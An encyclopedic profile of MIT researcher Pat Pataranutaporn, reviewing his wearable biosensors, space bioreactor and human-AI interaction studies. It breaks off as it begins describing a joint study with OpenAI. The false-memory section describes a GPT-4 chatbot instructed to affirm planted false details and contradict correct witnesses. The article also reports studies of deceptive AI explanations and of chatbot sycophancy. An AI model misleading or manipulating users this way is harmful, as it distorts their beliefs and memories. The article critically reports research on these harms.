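# Pat Pataranutaporn: career and research in human-AI interaction

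## Education and early work on wearable biological sensors

Pat Pataranutaporn is a Thai researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how artificial intelligence affects its users, particularly how they think, remember and form attachments. He became an assistant professor at the MIT Media Lab on September 1, 2025, according to the lab, where he also directs a research group and co-directs a program on AI and people. Much of the press coverage of his work concerns the false memories that chatbots can create and the dependence some users develop on them. According to his official MIT Media Lab profile, *Pat Pataranutaporn*, his research has "shaped legislation protecting children from companion AI."

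His first training was in biology, though, and the device at the center of his master's work at MIT measured the chemistry of saliva.

Pataranutaporn did his graduate work at the Media Lab, a research laboratory that combines engineering and science with art and design. He worked under Pattie Maes in Fluid Interfaces, one of several groups there in human-computer interaction, the field that designs computer systems for people and studies how people use them. Learning & the Brain's *Pattie E. Maes, PhD Profile* lists Maes as Germeshausen Professor of Media Arts and Sciences. In *Pat Pataranutaporn*, a 2023 interview for the Thai magazine art4d, Pataranutaporn told Nathatai Tangchadakorn that the "fluid" in the group's name stands for a seamless fit between people and technology.

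In the same interview he divided Maes's career into three periods, which help explain what he means by intelligence augmentation, the use of computers to strengthen human thinking rather than replace it. The first produced software that recommended things to users without waiting for a command. The second produced wearables, computers that people carry on the body. He credits Maes's group with originating both, but Maes was his professor, so the claim should be read with that in mind. The third period began when the group saw that a wearable can tell people they sleep badly or have a short attention span, yet they may not change their behavior and may feel more stressed. The group then turned to devices meant to help the wearer sleep, concentrate or think better. The same criticism applies fairly well to his own first large project, which also gave people information about their bodies.

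### From Thailand to MIT

Pataranutaporn comes from Songkhla, a province in southern Thailand, and took part in the country's Junior Science Talent Project from middle school on, Tangchadakorn writes. He spent his final year of high school in the United States as an exchange student. By his own account in I Am Scientist's *Pat Pataranutaporn*, an educational profile, that was when he came across a TED talk by Maes. MIT was his dream school, and it turned him down. (He also recalls how he learned to program: he found the source code of a Mario game online and turned every character into a dinosaur.)

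Pataranutaporn was in his first year at Arizona State University (ASU) in 2014–15. In April 2015, Intellectual Ventures' *Behind the Breakthrough* described him as a student of biological sciences and a researcher at the university's Swette Center for Environmental Biotechnology who wrote control software on the side. ASU's *Pat Pataranutaporn* lists student projects that include a device that captures protein from insects for food, a way for people to interact with a DNA computer, and a mind-controlled 3D printer. I Am A Scientist dates his Media Lab fellowship to 2019, so he completed his bachelor's degree and moved to Maes's group between his first year at ASU and 2019.

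The printer made food. Electrodes recorded the user's brain activity, and a machine-learning program classified the signals by emotion, estimating how pleasant and how intense the feeling was. Those estimates set the food's shape and size. "Mind-controlled" is a loose description, since the user did not deliberately choose the shape.

He also co-founded FREAK Lab, an open research lab in Bangkok, Thailand. MIT Media Lab's *A Chat with Pat Pataranutaporn on ACM Learning Center/IEEE TEMS* gives its full name as Futuristic Research in Enigmatic and Aesthetics. In *Pat Pataranutaporn on exploring the intersection of humans and artificial intelligence*, Dhillon calls the lab "anti-disciplinary", a blend of art, science and technology.

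### ARKHumanity

Pataranutaporn's best-documented student project, ARKHumanity, did not involve biology. It searched Twitter for messages from people in suicidal crisis. Five people who had never met before built the prototype in September 2014 at Hacks4Humanity, a 36-hour hackathon that ASU's Project Humanities ran with EqualityTV. *Changemaker Challenge winners reach out to those expressing thoughts of suicide*, an ASU News article from that academic year, describes the team. Pataranutaporn, a first-year biology student, worked with Jordan Bates, a doctoral student in applied mathematics who led the team; Bin Hong Lee, who studied software engineering; Ram Polur, an epidemiologist at the state health department; and Kacie McCollum, who taught at the University of Phoenix.

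The software first searched by keyword for phrases that suggest suicidal thoughts. Such a search returns far more messages than anyone can read, so the team used machine learning to train a filter that cut them to a manageable number, according to ASU News' *Grad student's research helps save lives through social media*. A person would then read each remaining message and decide whether it called for a response. If it did, trained responders from existing crisis organizations would make contact, start a conversation or share helpline details. The team kept people in the last two steps because it believed automated outreach would not do the same good.

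Bates modeled the system on FoodBorne Chicago, a health-department project that finds cases of food poisoning through social media. As evidence that Twitter was worth searching, he cited a 2013 article from Brigham Young University, whose researchers had found a correlation between suicide-related tweeting and actual suicide rates. The correlation supports searching Twitter, but it is little evidence of how often a single flagged message comes from someone in danger, and the tool's usefulness depended on that rate.

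According to Humanity X's *Pat Pataranutaporn*, he led ARKHumanity's visual design, designed its interface and coordinated between the project's technical and humanities sides. The team won the hackathon and then the $10,000 top prize in ASU's Changemaker Challenge, which it planned to spend on servers, legal costs and conference trips. Teen Lifeline, an Arizona crisis line, became a partner. The team planned to run a pilot, evaluate it, and give the tool to selected mental-health professionals by October 2015. The five members also formed an organization, and Humanity X's *People Matter* lists Bates as president and Pataranutaporn as director of innovation. Neither the university nor the organization gives an error rate for the filter or a count of people reached, so ARKHumanity is best regarded as a promising prototype.

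Around this time, Pataranutaporn told Intellectual Ventures that invention meant "creating something that is good for humankind in any form." Years later, he told I Am A Scientist that he used to think one could invent without worrying much about ethics. The two statements are compatible, since defining invention as good leaves little reason to question its ethics. ARKHumanity did raise ethical questions, because it scanned strangers' posts for signs of crisis and then had other strangers write to them.

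### Wearable Lab on Body

At MIT, he worked on wearable sensors that could run chemical tests. Wearables can track heart rate, breathing, skin conductance or brain waves all day, but they miss the chemistry that drives most of those signals. Chemical tests can detect biomarkers, substances whose levels indicate something about the state of the body, such as cortisol for stress. But each test usually works only once, for one biomarker chosen in advance. *Wearable Lab on Body* (2019), a paper for a conference on engineering in medicine, proposed a way to automate the tests and put them on the body. MIT Media Lab lists his coauthors as Abhinandan Jain, Casey Johnson, P. Shah and Maes.

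The user wears the device on the face, according to a trade-press article, *MIT's Wearable Lab Continuously Monitors Biomarkers Using Saliva*. One module draws in saliva. A cartridge holds a roll of paper sensors, which can cover several biomarkers, and the mechanism exposes a short section of the roll to the sample. The saliva reacts with the paper, and a color sensor measures the resulting color as red, green and blue values. A model converts these values into a concentration of the biomarker. The device then replaces the used sensor with the next one on the roll, and a smartphone application stores and analyzes the data.

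The "continuous" monitoring is therefore a series of separate tests, which presumably lasts until the roll runs out. The team used existing paper sensors, and its contribution was to feed and read them automatically and combine them with a record of movement.

An inertial measurement unit, the kind of motion sensor found in phones, records movement, and software can use that record to work out what the wearer is doing. Chemical readings are hard to interpret without this information, because a rise in cortisol means something different if the wearer was running than if they were sitting at a desk. The chemical readings can in turn show how a habit affects the body, which a step counter cannot.

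On its project page, the MIT Media Lab describes a fuller system that also has location tracking, brain-wave sensing, and a feedback module that warns the wearer about unhealthy behavior as it happens. The page presents this system as a vision, and the prototype consisted of only the saliva module, the cartridge, the motion sensor and the phone application. NASA, through its Translational Research Institute for Space Health, and the Media Lab's own Space Exploration Initiative each paid for part of the work, which could be useful to astronauts because they are far from a clinic.

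In his master's thesis, *Wearable Lab and BioFab on Body* (2020), Pataranutaporn presented example data from the device, what he called a preliminary evaluation, and a discussion of its limits. This is evidence of a working prototype, but showing that the readings are accurate enough for medicine would require comparing them with laboratory tests on many people. In the abstract, he does not claim such accuracy and writes that the platform "could aid" long-term studies of biomarkers and early diagnosis.

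Maes supervised the thesis, and the other committee members were George Church of Harvard Medical School and David Kong of the Media Lab. Pataranutaporn wanted biologists on the committee because he was after a closed loop, a system that would both sense biological information and "write" it to the body. BioFab was the part that would do the writing. MIT Media Lab's *Bio-Digital Wearables for Space Health Enhancement* describes it as a programmable "organ" worn on the body, a small bioreactor full of living cells with engineered genes. Light would switch the genes on and off (optogenetics), and different wavelengths would make the cells produce different substances, such as drugs, hormones or antibodies. When the saliva sensor detected a change in an astronaut's health, the controller would select a wavelength and the cells would make a small dose of the substance needed, even during a spacewalk.

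The group had built only the first of the two halves. On the same page, the group writes "we have built prototypes" of the saliva device but calls BioFab "proposed", with a first phase limited to a bioreactor making a few example compounds. That is very far from a wearable that doses its wearer. A closed loop also needs a much more reliable sensor than a health diary does, because an error that would be a nuisance in a diary would cause a wrong dose in a loop.

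The idea later appeared in art. Fathomers' *Cyberbiome* records a 2021 "bio-digital SmartSuit" that Pataranutaporn made with Maes, Kong, the synthetic biologist Christopher Voigt and others for an exhibition of art made from life.

### Living Bits and MicroPET

*Living Bits*, a more theoretical paper from March 2020, also concerned living cells. It proposed that designers of computer interfaces treat microbes as small computers. Pataranutaporn and Angela Vujic were joint first authors, and the other authors were Kong, Maes and Misha Sra of the University of California, Santa Barbara. The MIT Media Lab lists the paper as a best paper at the Augmented Humans conference.

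Like a computer chip, a microbe takes inputs, such as chemicals, light, heat or a magnetic field. It processes them with genes, which biologists can wire into circuits that behave like a chip's logic gates. Its outputs include pigment, smell, movement and enzymes. It is slower than a chip, but it runs on sugar and rots away when discarded. Pataranutaporn and colleagues then sorted about two dozen existing projects by use: embodying information, communicating, enhancing objects, materializing things, or playing. One team had engineered gut bacteria, eaten in yogurt, to color a person's feces when the bacteria detect signs of disease. In another project, a player uses lights to steer a single-celled organism and score goals in a soccer game.

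The paper is a useful survey of a young field, but its argument that microbes are computers is less convincing because several of the examples have little to do with computing. Fungus that grows into packaging-like material and bacteria that grow into a fabric produce materials, and the authors noted that such products serve their purpose regardless of the living microbe. They also chose projects for being creative and distinctive, so the survey can show what people have tried but not whether a microbe ever did a job better than a chip would have. They acknowledged that biological systems are less predictable than digital ones, that few interface designers have access to a laboratory, and that nobody understands cells well enough to be sure what an engineered one will do. They also worried that using microbes as parts encourages people to see other life as material, and asked designers to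 aim for symbiosis. Three years later, Pataranutaporn helped organize a workshop on the same theme, *Living Bits and Radical Aminos* (Forman, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023).

Pataranutaporn was a doctoral student by the time his biological work reached orbit, and his own research had largely moved on to AI. The work was part of MicroPET, an experiment in recycling plastic on the International Space Station. MIT Media Lab's *MicroPET* lists him on a team with Xin Liu, Sunanda Sharma, Patrick Chwalek and Ariel Ekblaw from the Media Lab, and biologists from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Harvard Medical School and Cornell. Seed Health, a probiotics company, funded the experiment.

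The experiment converts PET, the plastic used in drink bottles, in two steps. In the first chamber, an enzyme called PETase breaks a film of PET into chemical building blocks. A pump moves these to a second chamber, where an engineered strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* turns them into beta-ketoadipic acid, an ingredient for a nylon with better properties than the common kind. Growing bacteria in space normally takes a lot of astronauts' time, so the team designed the box to run without them. It feeds the culture, moves portions into fresh medium on a programmed schedule, and tracks temperature and the cloudiness of the liquid, which indicates how much the bacteria have grown. It also preserves samples so that biologists on the ground can later sequence the genes and study the proteins.

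A SpaceX rocket carried the experiment into orbit on November 26, 2022. Two days later, in *Enzymes and Bacteria Sent on Mission To Upcycle Plastics*, O'Neil (2022) reported for the National Renewable Energy Laboratory that it would run entirely on its own. Liu, Pataranutaporn, Fram and colleagues published the results in *npj Microgravity* in 2025. Seed Health's *Sending trash transforming bacteria into space* summarizes them and is fairly candid for a funder's account. Over 43 days in orbit, the system started its programmed schedule, grew cultures and collected data without help from the crew. But a brief power failure on the station disrupted the bioreactor, which had power for less than a quarter of its time there. The temperature on board was also higher and less steady than planned, and some of the data were inconclusive.

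The hardware was the most successful part of the experiment. The team built the system from 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts and published the design, with suggested improvements, so that small research groups and students can fly their own versions. The flight was much less informative about the biological question of how weightlessness and radiation affect the recycling process. Temperature alone changes how fast enzymes work and bacteria grow, so with the temperature drifting and the power mostly off, it would be hard to attribute any difference from a run on Earth to weightlessness or radiation.

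## Doctoral research on AI that supports thinking and learning

Pataranutaporn's work moved gradually from the body to the mind. In March 2020, the Augmented Humans conference published both *Living Bits* and a paper on Wearable Reasoner, a device that listens to arguments and reports whether they include evidence. A paper on Wearable Wisdom, an audio system for passing on advice, followed in April, according to his MIT Media Lab publication list. He coauthored both wearable papers, which appeared before his master's thesis on saliva sensors and engineered cells. He had already returned to the problem behind ARKHumanity in a 2019 paper with Jones, Picard and others on sorting online posts by suicide risk. His biology work also continued, with MicroPET flying in 2022, but most of his papers from 2021 onward are about AI and the people who use it.

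He told I Am A Scientist that his change of mind about the ethics of invention led him to ask whether his creations were "just cool or actually serving a positive purpose in the world." He has not said when this change happened. It does little to explain why he left biology, since a health monitor for astronauts clearly serves a positive purpose, but it fits with how he later regularly ran experiments on how his own systems affect people.

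### Wearable Reasoner and AI that asks questions

Valdemar Danry, a graduate student in Fluid Interfaces, was the first author of the Wearable Reasoner paper. He combines AI with cognitive science and philosophy, according to MIT Media Lab's *Valdemar Danry*, and went on to write many papers with Pataranutaporn. *Wearable Reasoner* (Danry et al., 2020) presented the device as a proof of concept. Pataranutaporn described it as a pair of smart glasses in a podcast interview with Ross Dawson, Thriving on Overload's *Pat Pataranutaporn on human flourishing with AI, augmenting reasoning, enhancing motivation* (2025).

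The software uses argument mining, a technique for finding claims and the reasons people give for them. A classifier labels each argument the wearer hears as having evidence or not. It was right 90.5 percent of the time on average, according to *Trust Me, I’m an AI*, an article on the electronics site Hackster. The device can give the wearer only this label, or it can also explain the label by repeating some of the evidence it found.

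Wearable Reasoner checks whether a speaker has offered evidence for a claim, and leaves the listener to judge whether that evidence is true or sufficient. If a speaker says only that violent video games cause aggression, the device would report that the claim has no support. If the speaker adds that one player stabbed another after losing a game of Counter-Strike, the device would presumably report that the claim is supported and, in the explaining mode, mention the stabbing, even though a single stabbing is very weak evidence about players in general.

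In the experiment, people heard arguments on socially divisive issues and rated how far they agreed with each one, how reasonable they found it, and how willing they would be to donate to an organization that backed the claim. The team compared verdicts given with and without explanations. According to MIT Media Lab's *Wearable Reasoner*, explanations led people to agree more with claims that came with evidence than with those that did not, and to find them more reasonable. The lab reports no such effect on willingness to donate.

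The team calls this an improvement in rationality, but people who simply obeyed the device would have given much the same ratings. The Hackster writer similarly worried about an ever-present voice that tells people what to believe. The team answered that explanations guard against over-reliance by letting the wearer learn from the system, but an explanation still gives the listener a conclusion.

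Three years later, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested an AI that withheld its conclusion. They asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. One condition gave no feedback. In another, an AI stated whether the reasoning held and why. In the third, the AI turned the same information into a question. For the Counter-Strike argument, the question was roughly whether one player's aggression shows that anyone who plays a violent game will be aggressive. Readers have to answer the question themselves, and may notice the overgeneralization as they do.

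People who got questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than people who got explanations or nothing. The only accuracy figures available come from a short business summary, Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!*, and cover just the Counter-Strike example. Half of the participants who saw it as a plain statement accepted it as logical, while 70 percent of those who saw the question caught the fallacy. The average for the whole experiment could be quite different. Questions also made people want more information before deciding, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

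That last result is welcome, but it also suggests another explanation for the first. Questions may make people more suspicious of everything, which would help them catch bad arguments but might also lead them to reject good ones. The benefit therefore also depends on how people treat valid statements, but the gain that the team reports is for invalid ones. The AI in the experiment was also always correct, unlike any real system. Finally, the participants judged logic rather than truth, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Pataranutaporn blurred this distinction in 2025 when he told Dawson that questions helped people tell true information from false.

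In 2025, Danry, Pataranutaporn, Groh and Epstein found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. People who noticed that an explanation was illogical were better able to tell that the AI was deceiving them, so the MIT Media Lab recommended teaching logic. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages and suggests questions about them. Its 18 test users read more attentively, but some disliked it because it got in the way of what they wanted from the text. Danry had already written a master's thesis on AI and reasoning under Maes, *AI Enhanced Reasoning* (2023).

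### AI-generated characters

The second line of work began with deepfakes, the AI-made videos best known for fake news and fraud. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Pataranutaporn, Danry, Joanne Leong, Misha Sra and others proposed using the same technology for learning and well-being. They used the term "AI-generated characters" for the resulting synthetic faces, voices or personalities, which were often modeled on real people. Leong was a graduate student at the Media Lab, and Sra, the computer scientist who had worked on *Living Bits*, was the senior author.

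The team also released free software for making such characters, which can run in a web browser. A teacher supplies a picture of a face and either a script or a voice recording. WaveNet turns a script into speech, Wav2Lip matches the lips to the sound, and a third model animates the face. The teacher gets a video of the character giving the lecture.

In *AI-Generated Virtual Instructors Based on Liked or Admired People Can Improve Motivation* (2022), joint first authors Leong, Danry and Pataranutaporn and their colleagues tested whether it matters whose face a lecturer has. They showed 134 people aged 18 to 35 an online lecture based on material from the World Health Organization. A randomly chosen half saw a lecturer with Elon Musk's face, picked because opinions of him varied. The other half saw "Allen Mann", a man of the same age and race whose face an AI had invented. The slides, voice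 and gestures were identical, and everyone knew that the lecturer was AI-generated. Participants rated their motivation right after the lecture and took a 20-question test a week later.

Seeing Musk's face motivated learners who liked him but put off some who disliked him. On a five-point scale of wanting to learn more advanced material from the instructor, those who liked Musk averaged 4.28 and those who disliked him averaged 1.77, compared with 3.27 for people who saw the stranger. Neither group's test scores differed significantly from those of the people taught by the stranger. Among those who saw Musk, the strongest admirers scored lower on the test than moderate admirers (10.5 against 17.4), but the admirer groups had only 12 and 16 members, so this difference could easily be noise.

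The motivation result is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned which face people saw, but not whether they liked it. Only 18 of the 67 people who saw Musk said they liked him, and those people may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much they enjoy lectures from computer-generated characters. In the 2025 interview, Pataranutaporn said that learners were more motivated by a virtual Musk than by a generic character. He recalled that Musk was "a hero to many people" at the time, but most people in this sample were neutral about him.

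Leong led a 2024 study, with Pataranutaporn and Danry among the coauthors, in which AI adapted the context of vocabulary lessons to the learner, and motivation again improved. The same year, Pataranutaporn worked with a Thai company, KASIKORN Business-Technology Group (KBTG), on interactive virtual instructors for financial education, and that team also reported gains in motivation and engagement. These studies extend the earlier lecture study more than they replicate it, and the research teams overlap.

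### What people believe about a chatbot

Pataranutaporn and Ruby Liu, another MIT graduate student, worked with Maes and Ed Finn of Arizona State University to test whether a description could change how people feel about the same chatbot. They asked 310 people to talk with a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they randomly split the participants into three groups and told one that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about the user, and the third that it was manipulative.

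About half of the participants talked to the same chatbot, which was based on GPT-3, a large language model (an AI system trained on text to produce text) that preceded ChatGPT. The others all talked to the same version of ELIZA, a 1960s MIT program that replies by fixed rules.

Most people believed the kinder descriptions. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* puts the share at 88 percent in the caring group and 79 percent in the no-motive group, but less than half of the people warned about manipulation thought the chatbot was malicious. The published paper, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues' *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), has a supplement with the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

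| What the researchers told people | GPT-3: trustworthy | GPT-3: empathetic | ELIZA: trustworthy | ELIZA: empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about you | 5.13 | 5.24 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 4.15 | 1.88 | 1.49 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 3.88 | 2.02 | 1.62 |

An introduction of a sentence or two changed GPT-3's ratings by more than a point. The differences were not statistically significant for ELIZA, presumably because nearly everyone found the program repetitive and nonsensical whatever the introduction.

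The researchers also measured how positive or negative each message was and found what they describe as a feedback loop. A user who expects hostility writes more coldly, the language model answers in the same tone, and the answer confirms the expectation.

The supplement supports the downward half of this loop better than the upward half. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot manipulative, both sides' messages grew more negative over the conversation by two measures of sentiment. Among those who thought it caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive on one measure and narrowly missed significance on the other, while the users' messages showed no significant trend. The researchers grouped people here by what they believed after the chat rather than by what they had heard before it, so some may have concluded that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation went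 badly.

Ratings of trust and empathy measure people's impressions of a chatbot, not whether it deserves trust, understands anyone or gives good advice. This experiment shows the difference, because the ratings changed while the system stayed the same. People in the caring group also rated GPT-3 as more effective at giving mental-health advice, though nobody checked whether the advice had helped. Trust and perceived empathy do not always change together. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, a 2026 experiment, people rated AI as more empathetic after five days of friendly chats than after five days of journaling, but did not trust it more.

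GPT-3 is now an old system. The introduction mattered more for the better of the two chatbots, so it may matter even more for current ones, but a comparison of two programs built more than fifty years apart is weak evidence of a trend.

### Future You

Future You lets people talk to a character modeled on themselves at age 60. Pataranutaporn and Danry had published a short paper on conversing with past, future and alternative selves in 2021, and the later system tested the idea. Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues described the system in *Future You* (2024). They built it with KBTG, where Kavin Winson worked, and with Hal Hershfield, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Hershfield studies future self-continuity, the degree to which people feel connected to the person they will become. People with more of it tend to save more money and have better mental health.

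The user first answers questions about their life so far, including low points, turning points and the people who matter most, and then about the career, finances and family they hope to have at 60. The software puts the answers into a template describing a successful 60-year-old and sends it to GPT-3.5 with further questions. The model writes a set of "future memories". If a user hopes to teach high school biology in Boston, for example, the model might invent a struggling student whom the retired teacher once helped to pass. The memories form a backstory that keeps the character consistent. An image-editing model called StyleCLIP adds wrinkles and white hair to the user's photo, which becomes the character's profile picture. The character opens the chat with phrases like "when I was your age" and mentions that the real future might turn out differently.

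Pataranutaporn told Dawson that the system extrapolates from a person's current behavior. This is an exaggeration, because the system mostly describes a life in which users got what they said they wanted. The paper's phrase, "ideal future self", is more accurate.

The team recruited 400 people aged 18 to 30 for the experiment and kept 344 after excluding those who failed attention checks or had technical problems. It randomly assigned them to one of four conditions: a 10-to-30-minute chat with the future self, a chat with a generic assistant, the life questionnaire without a chat, or only the surveys before and after. All changes below are on seven-point scales.

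Future self-continuity rose by 0.42 points in the Future You group, significantly more than in any other group. It rose by 0.22 points, about half as much, among participants who only wrote about their future in the questionnaire, by 0.06 with the generic chatbot, and not at all in the survey-only group.

Anxiety fell by 0.68 points with Future You and 0.12 with the generic chatbot, a difference that just missed statistical significance. It rose by 0.21 in the survey-only group. Negative emotions overall fell by 0.63 with Future You and 0.38 with the generic chatbot. Some of the emotional benefit may therefore come from chatting with any friendly AI, and the stronger evidence for simulating an older self is the result on future self-continuity. Optimism, self-esteem, self-reflection and concern for future consequences did not improve significantly.

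One weakness is the uneven group sizes, with 73 people in Future You and 103 in the generic chat. If more people were excluded from Future You, the more complicated system, those who remained may have been the ones it suited.

A bigger limitation is that the team surveyed people immediately after a single session and never followed up, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone was less anxious the next day, let alone saved more money. The team also warned that a false picture of the future could lead people to make worse decisions in the present, and that people might rely too much on such a character. A public version was running by March 2025, with users in more than 190 countries, according to Pataranutaporn.

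### The dissertation

Pataranutaporn gathered this work into his doctoral dissertation, *Cyborg Psychology*, in September 2024. Maes supervised it, and the other committee members were Yoon Kim, a computer scientist at MIT, and Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford's communication department. The title refers to his approach of studying how AI changes human psychology, then using the findings to design AI that helps people flourish. He argues that people and AI systems shape each other, often unpredictably, so nobody can judge a system by examining the machine alone.

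The chatbot experiment is his best evidence for this, since users' beliefs changed how they perceived the same model. The study of AI-framed questions comes closest to completing both parts, because it compared two designs for dealing with a known weakness in human reasoning. The systems he names in the abstract, Wearable Reasoner, the virtual characters and Future You, mostly address the second part. Each aims at a different aspect of flourishing: rationality, motivation to learn, and long-term thinking.

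Flourishing develops over years, but most of these experiments measured people within minutes. The longest delay was the week before the test on the virtual lecture, and scores on that test did not improve. When Dawson asked in 2025 whether people still think better once the AI is gone, Pataranutaporn replied that his team had not yet studied it.

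## Studies of false memories and dependence on chatbots

Most of the experiments in the dissertation tested whether AI could help people. The month before it was completed, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) reported an experiment on whether AI could harm them, in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. It used a chatbot they had built to give people false memories, which are recollections of things that did not happen or that happened differently.

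The interest in memory began with helping people remember. Samantha Chan and Wazeer Zulfikar, two of the coauthors, had just worked with Maes to build Memoro, a memory aid based on a large language model. The new paper also used an idea from Pataranutaporn's study of beliefs about chatbots, the feedback loop between what users expect and what a chatbot replies, to explain how a mistake could become entrenched.

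Pataranutaporn studied the harms of AI with collaborators who had expertise and resources that the Media Lab lacked. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, contributed a method for studying false memories that she had been developing since the 1970s. OpenAI provided ChatGPT and data on its users, and the lawyer Robert Mahari worked with him on the case for regulation.

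### False memories

In Loftus's misinformation method, people first watch an event. A researcher then asks questions that mention a false detail as if it were known to be true, and later tests whether people remember the detail as part of the event. The question "Did the customer get down when the robber with the tattoo threatened him?" appears to be about the customer, so people may accept the tattoo without checking whether they remember it. Loftus also showed that wording alone can affect people's answers. In her 1974 study with John Palmer, people who had watched a car accident gave different speed estimates depending on whether the question used "collided", "bumped" or another verb.

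Chan, Pataranutaporn and Aditya Suri designed the new experiment and were joint lead authors of the paper, while Maes and Loftus supervised. They recruited 200 people online and told them only that the study was about reactions to crime footage. Everyone watched a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a supermarket, then played Pac-Man for about as long.

The team randomly assigned the participants to four groups of 50. The control group answered no questions before the memory test. The other three groups answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, one on an online form, one with a scripted chatbot, and one with a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. Five of the questions contained a false detail: that the robbers came by car, or that a robber had a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie or a tattoo. The researchers told both chatbot groups they were talking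 to an AI police chatbot.

The results need to be interpreted in light of GPT-4's instructions, which were to confirm any answer that matched either the truth or the planted falsehood, and to describe other answers as out of line with the evidence. When one participant agreed that there was a camera where the robbers had left their car, the chatbot confirmed this, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. When a participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. That participant later reported seeing one.

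After another short break, everyone rated whether they had seen each of the five details, among other things, and 194 people took the same test again a week later. These are the average numbers of false details that people reported having seen, out of five:

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
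| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

On the first day, the GPT-4 chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the form. Its users averaged 1.82 false memories out of a possible five, or 36.4 percent. In places the paper calls this figure the percentage of users who were misled. That percentage could be much higher, since a person needed to accept only one false detail to be misled.

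The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the form, so a chat window by itself seems to add little. GPT-4's feedback probably caused the extra false memories. However, the direct comparison between the two chatbots is a bit fragile, because it was significant at p = 0.04 after a lenient correction for multiple comparisons and would probably have failed the stricter Bonferroni correction named in the paper's methods section.

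The false memories lasted, as the paper emphasizes, but the gap between the groups narrowed, and after a week the GPT-4 group differed significantly only from the control group. The control group's average had almost doubled, even though nobody had asked its members leading questions. The first memory test may have contributed by asking them whether they had seen a knife or a tattoo. Confidence is better evidence of a lasting effect. On a scale from 0 to 3, the GPT-4 group's confidence in its false memories averaged 1.12 after a week, significantly higher than the 0.79 for the scripted chatbot group and 0.68 for the control group.

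Chan and colleagues attribute the effect partly to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they already believe. This doesn't fit the tattoo exchange well, because the chatbot contradicted a user who was right. It had instructions to defend a false story, so it was more like a biased interrogator than a flatterer. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming feedback from human interviewers also increased false memories. Their own experiment had no human interviewer, so it cannot show that a chatbot is worse than a police officer who gives the same feedback, although a chatbot could question far more witnesses.

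The team also looked for traits that made people susceptible. People with less experience of chatbots formed more false memories, but so did people with more experience of AI in general. The team suggests that general familiarity with AI makes people less wary without teaching them how chatbots fail. That is possible, but the team tested sixteen factors on only 200 people, and such an odd pair of results may not replicate.

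Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok, then at the University of the Thai Chamber of Commerce in Bangkok, joined Pataranutaporn, Chan, Loftus and Maes for two follow-up studies that they presented at conferences in 2025. In the first, *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), they showed 200 people 24 images and, after an unrelated task, a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the same images, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos made from the originals, or AI-generated videos made from the edited versions. Some edits added soldiers to a scene or removed visible effects of climate change.

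People who saw videos of edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as the control group, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. However, the control group had seen the true images twice, which should improve memory, so part of the gap may come from their unusually good recall. Edits to people led to the most false memories, but edits to the surroundings led to the largest increase over the control group (2.2 times).

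The second follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat*, tested a subtler technique in which a chatbot slips false information into a conversation. This also increased false memories, according to the paper's full title in the MIT Media Lab publication list.

The researchers planted the falsehoods in all three studies, so the results show what AI can do to memory when someone sets it up to mislead, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. They point out that language models also make false statements by accident. But a chatbot rarely has reason to talk about an event that its user witnessed, and one that made an accidental error would not usually claim to have police records. Photographs are a more realistic worry, because phones already offer to remove people from pictures or merge several shots into one. Still, the researchers chose edits that changed what a picture meant, which most people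 who brighten a holiday photo do not do.

Pataranutaporn and his co-authors also propose using the effect to help people, such as by softening the memories of those with post-traumatic stress disorder. They say this would need extensive ethical consideration. The proposal is awkward for Pataranutaporn, who had spent years building tools to help people notice unsupported claims, because patients would benefit only by believing something untrue.

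### The OpenAI experiment

OpenAI began to study its users' emotional attachment because it gave ChatGPT a more humanlike voice in 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that outside testers thanked the chatbot more often when it used this voice, and that some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The company's safety researchers then teamed up with the Media Lab researchers, who had experience in human-computer interaction.

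OpenAI and MIT published two joint studies in March 2025. OpenAI led the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, which used software to analyze nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and combined the results with user surveys. OpenAI staff were its main authors, and Pataranutaporn was among the contributors from MIT.

The MIT team ran the second study, a randomized experiment reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The paper has seven authors from the Media Lab and four from OpenAI. Cathy Mengying Fang and Auren Liu are listed first and Pataranutaporn sixth, just before Maes, so he contributed to the study but did not lead it.

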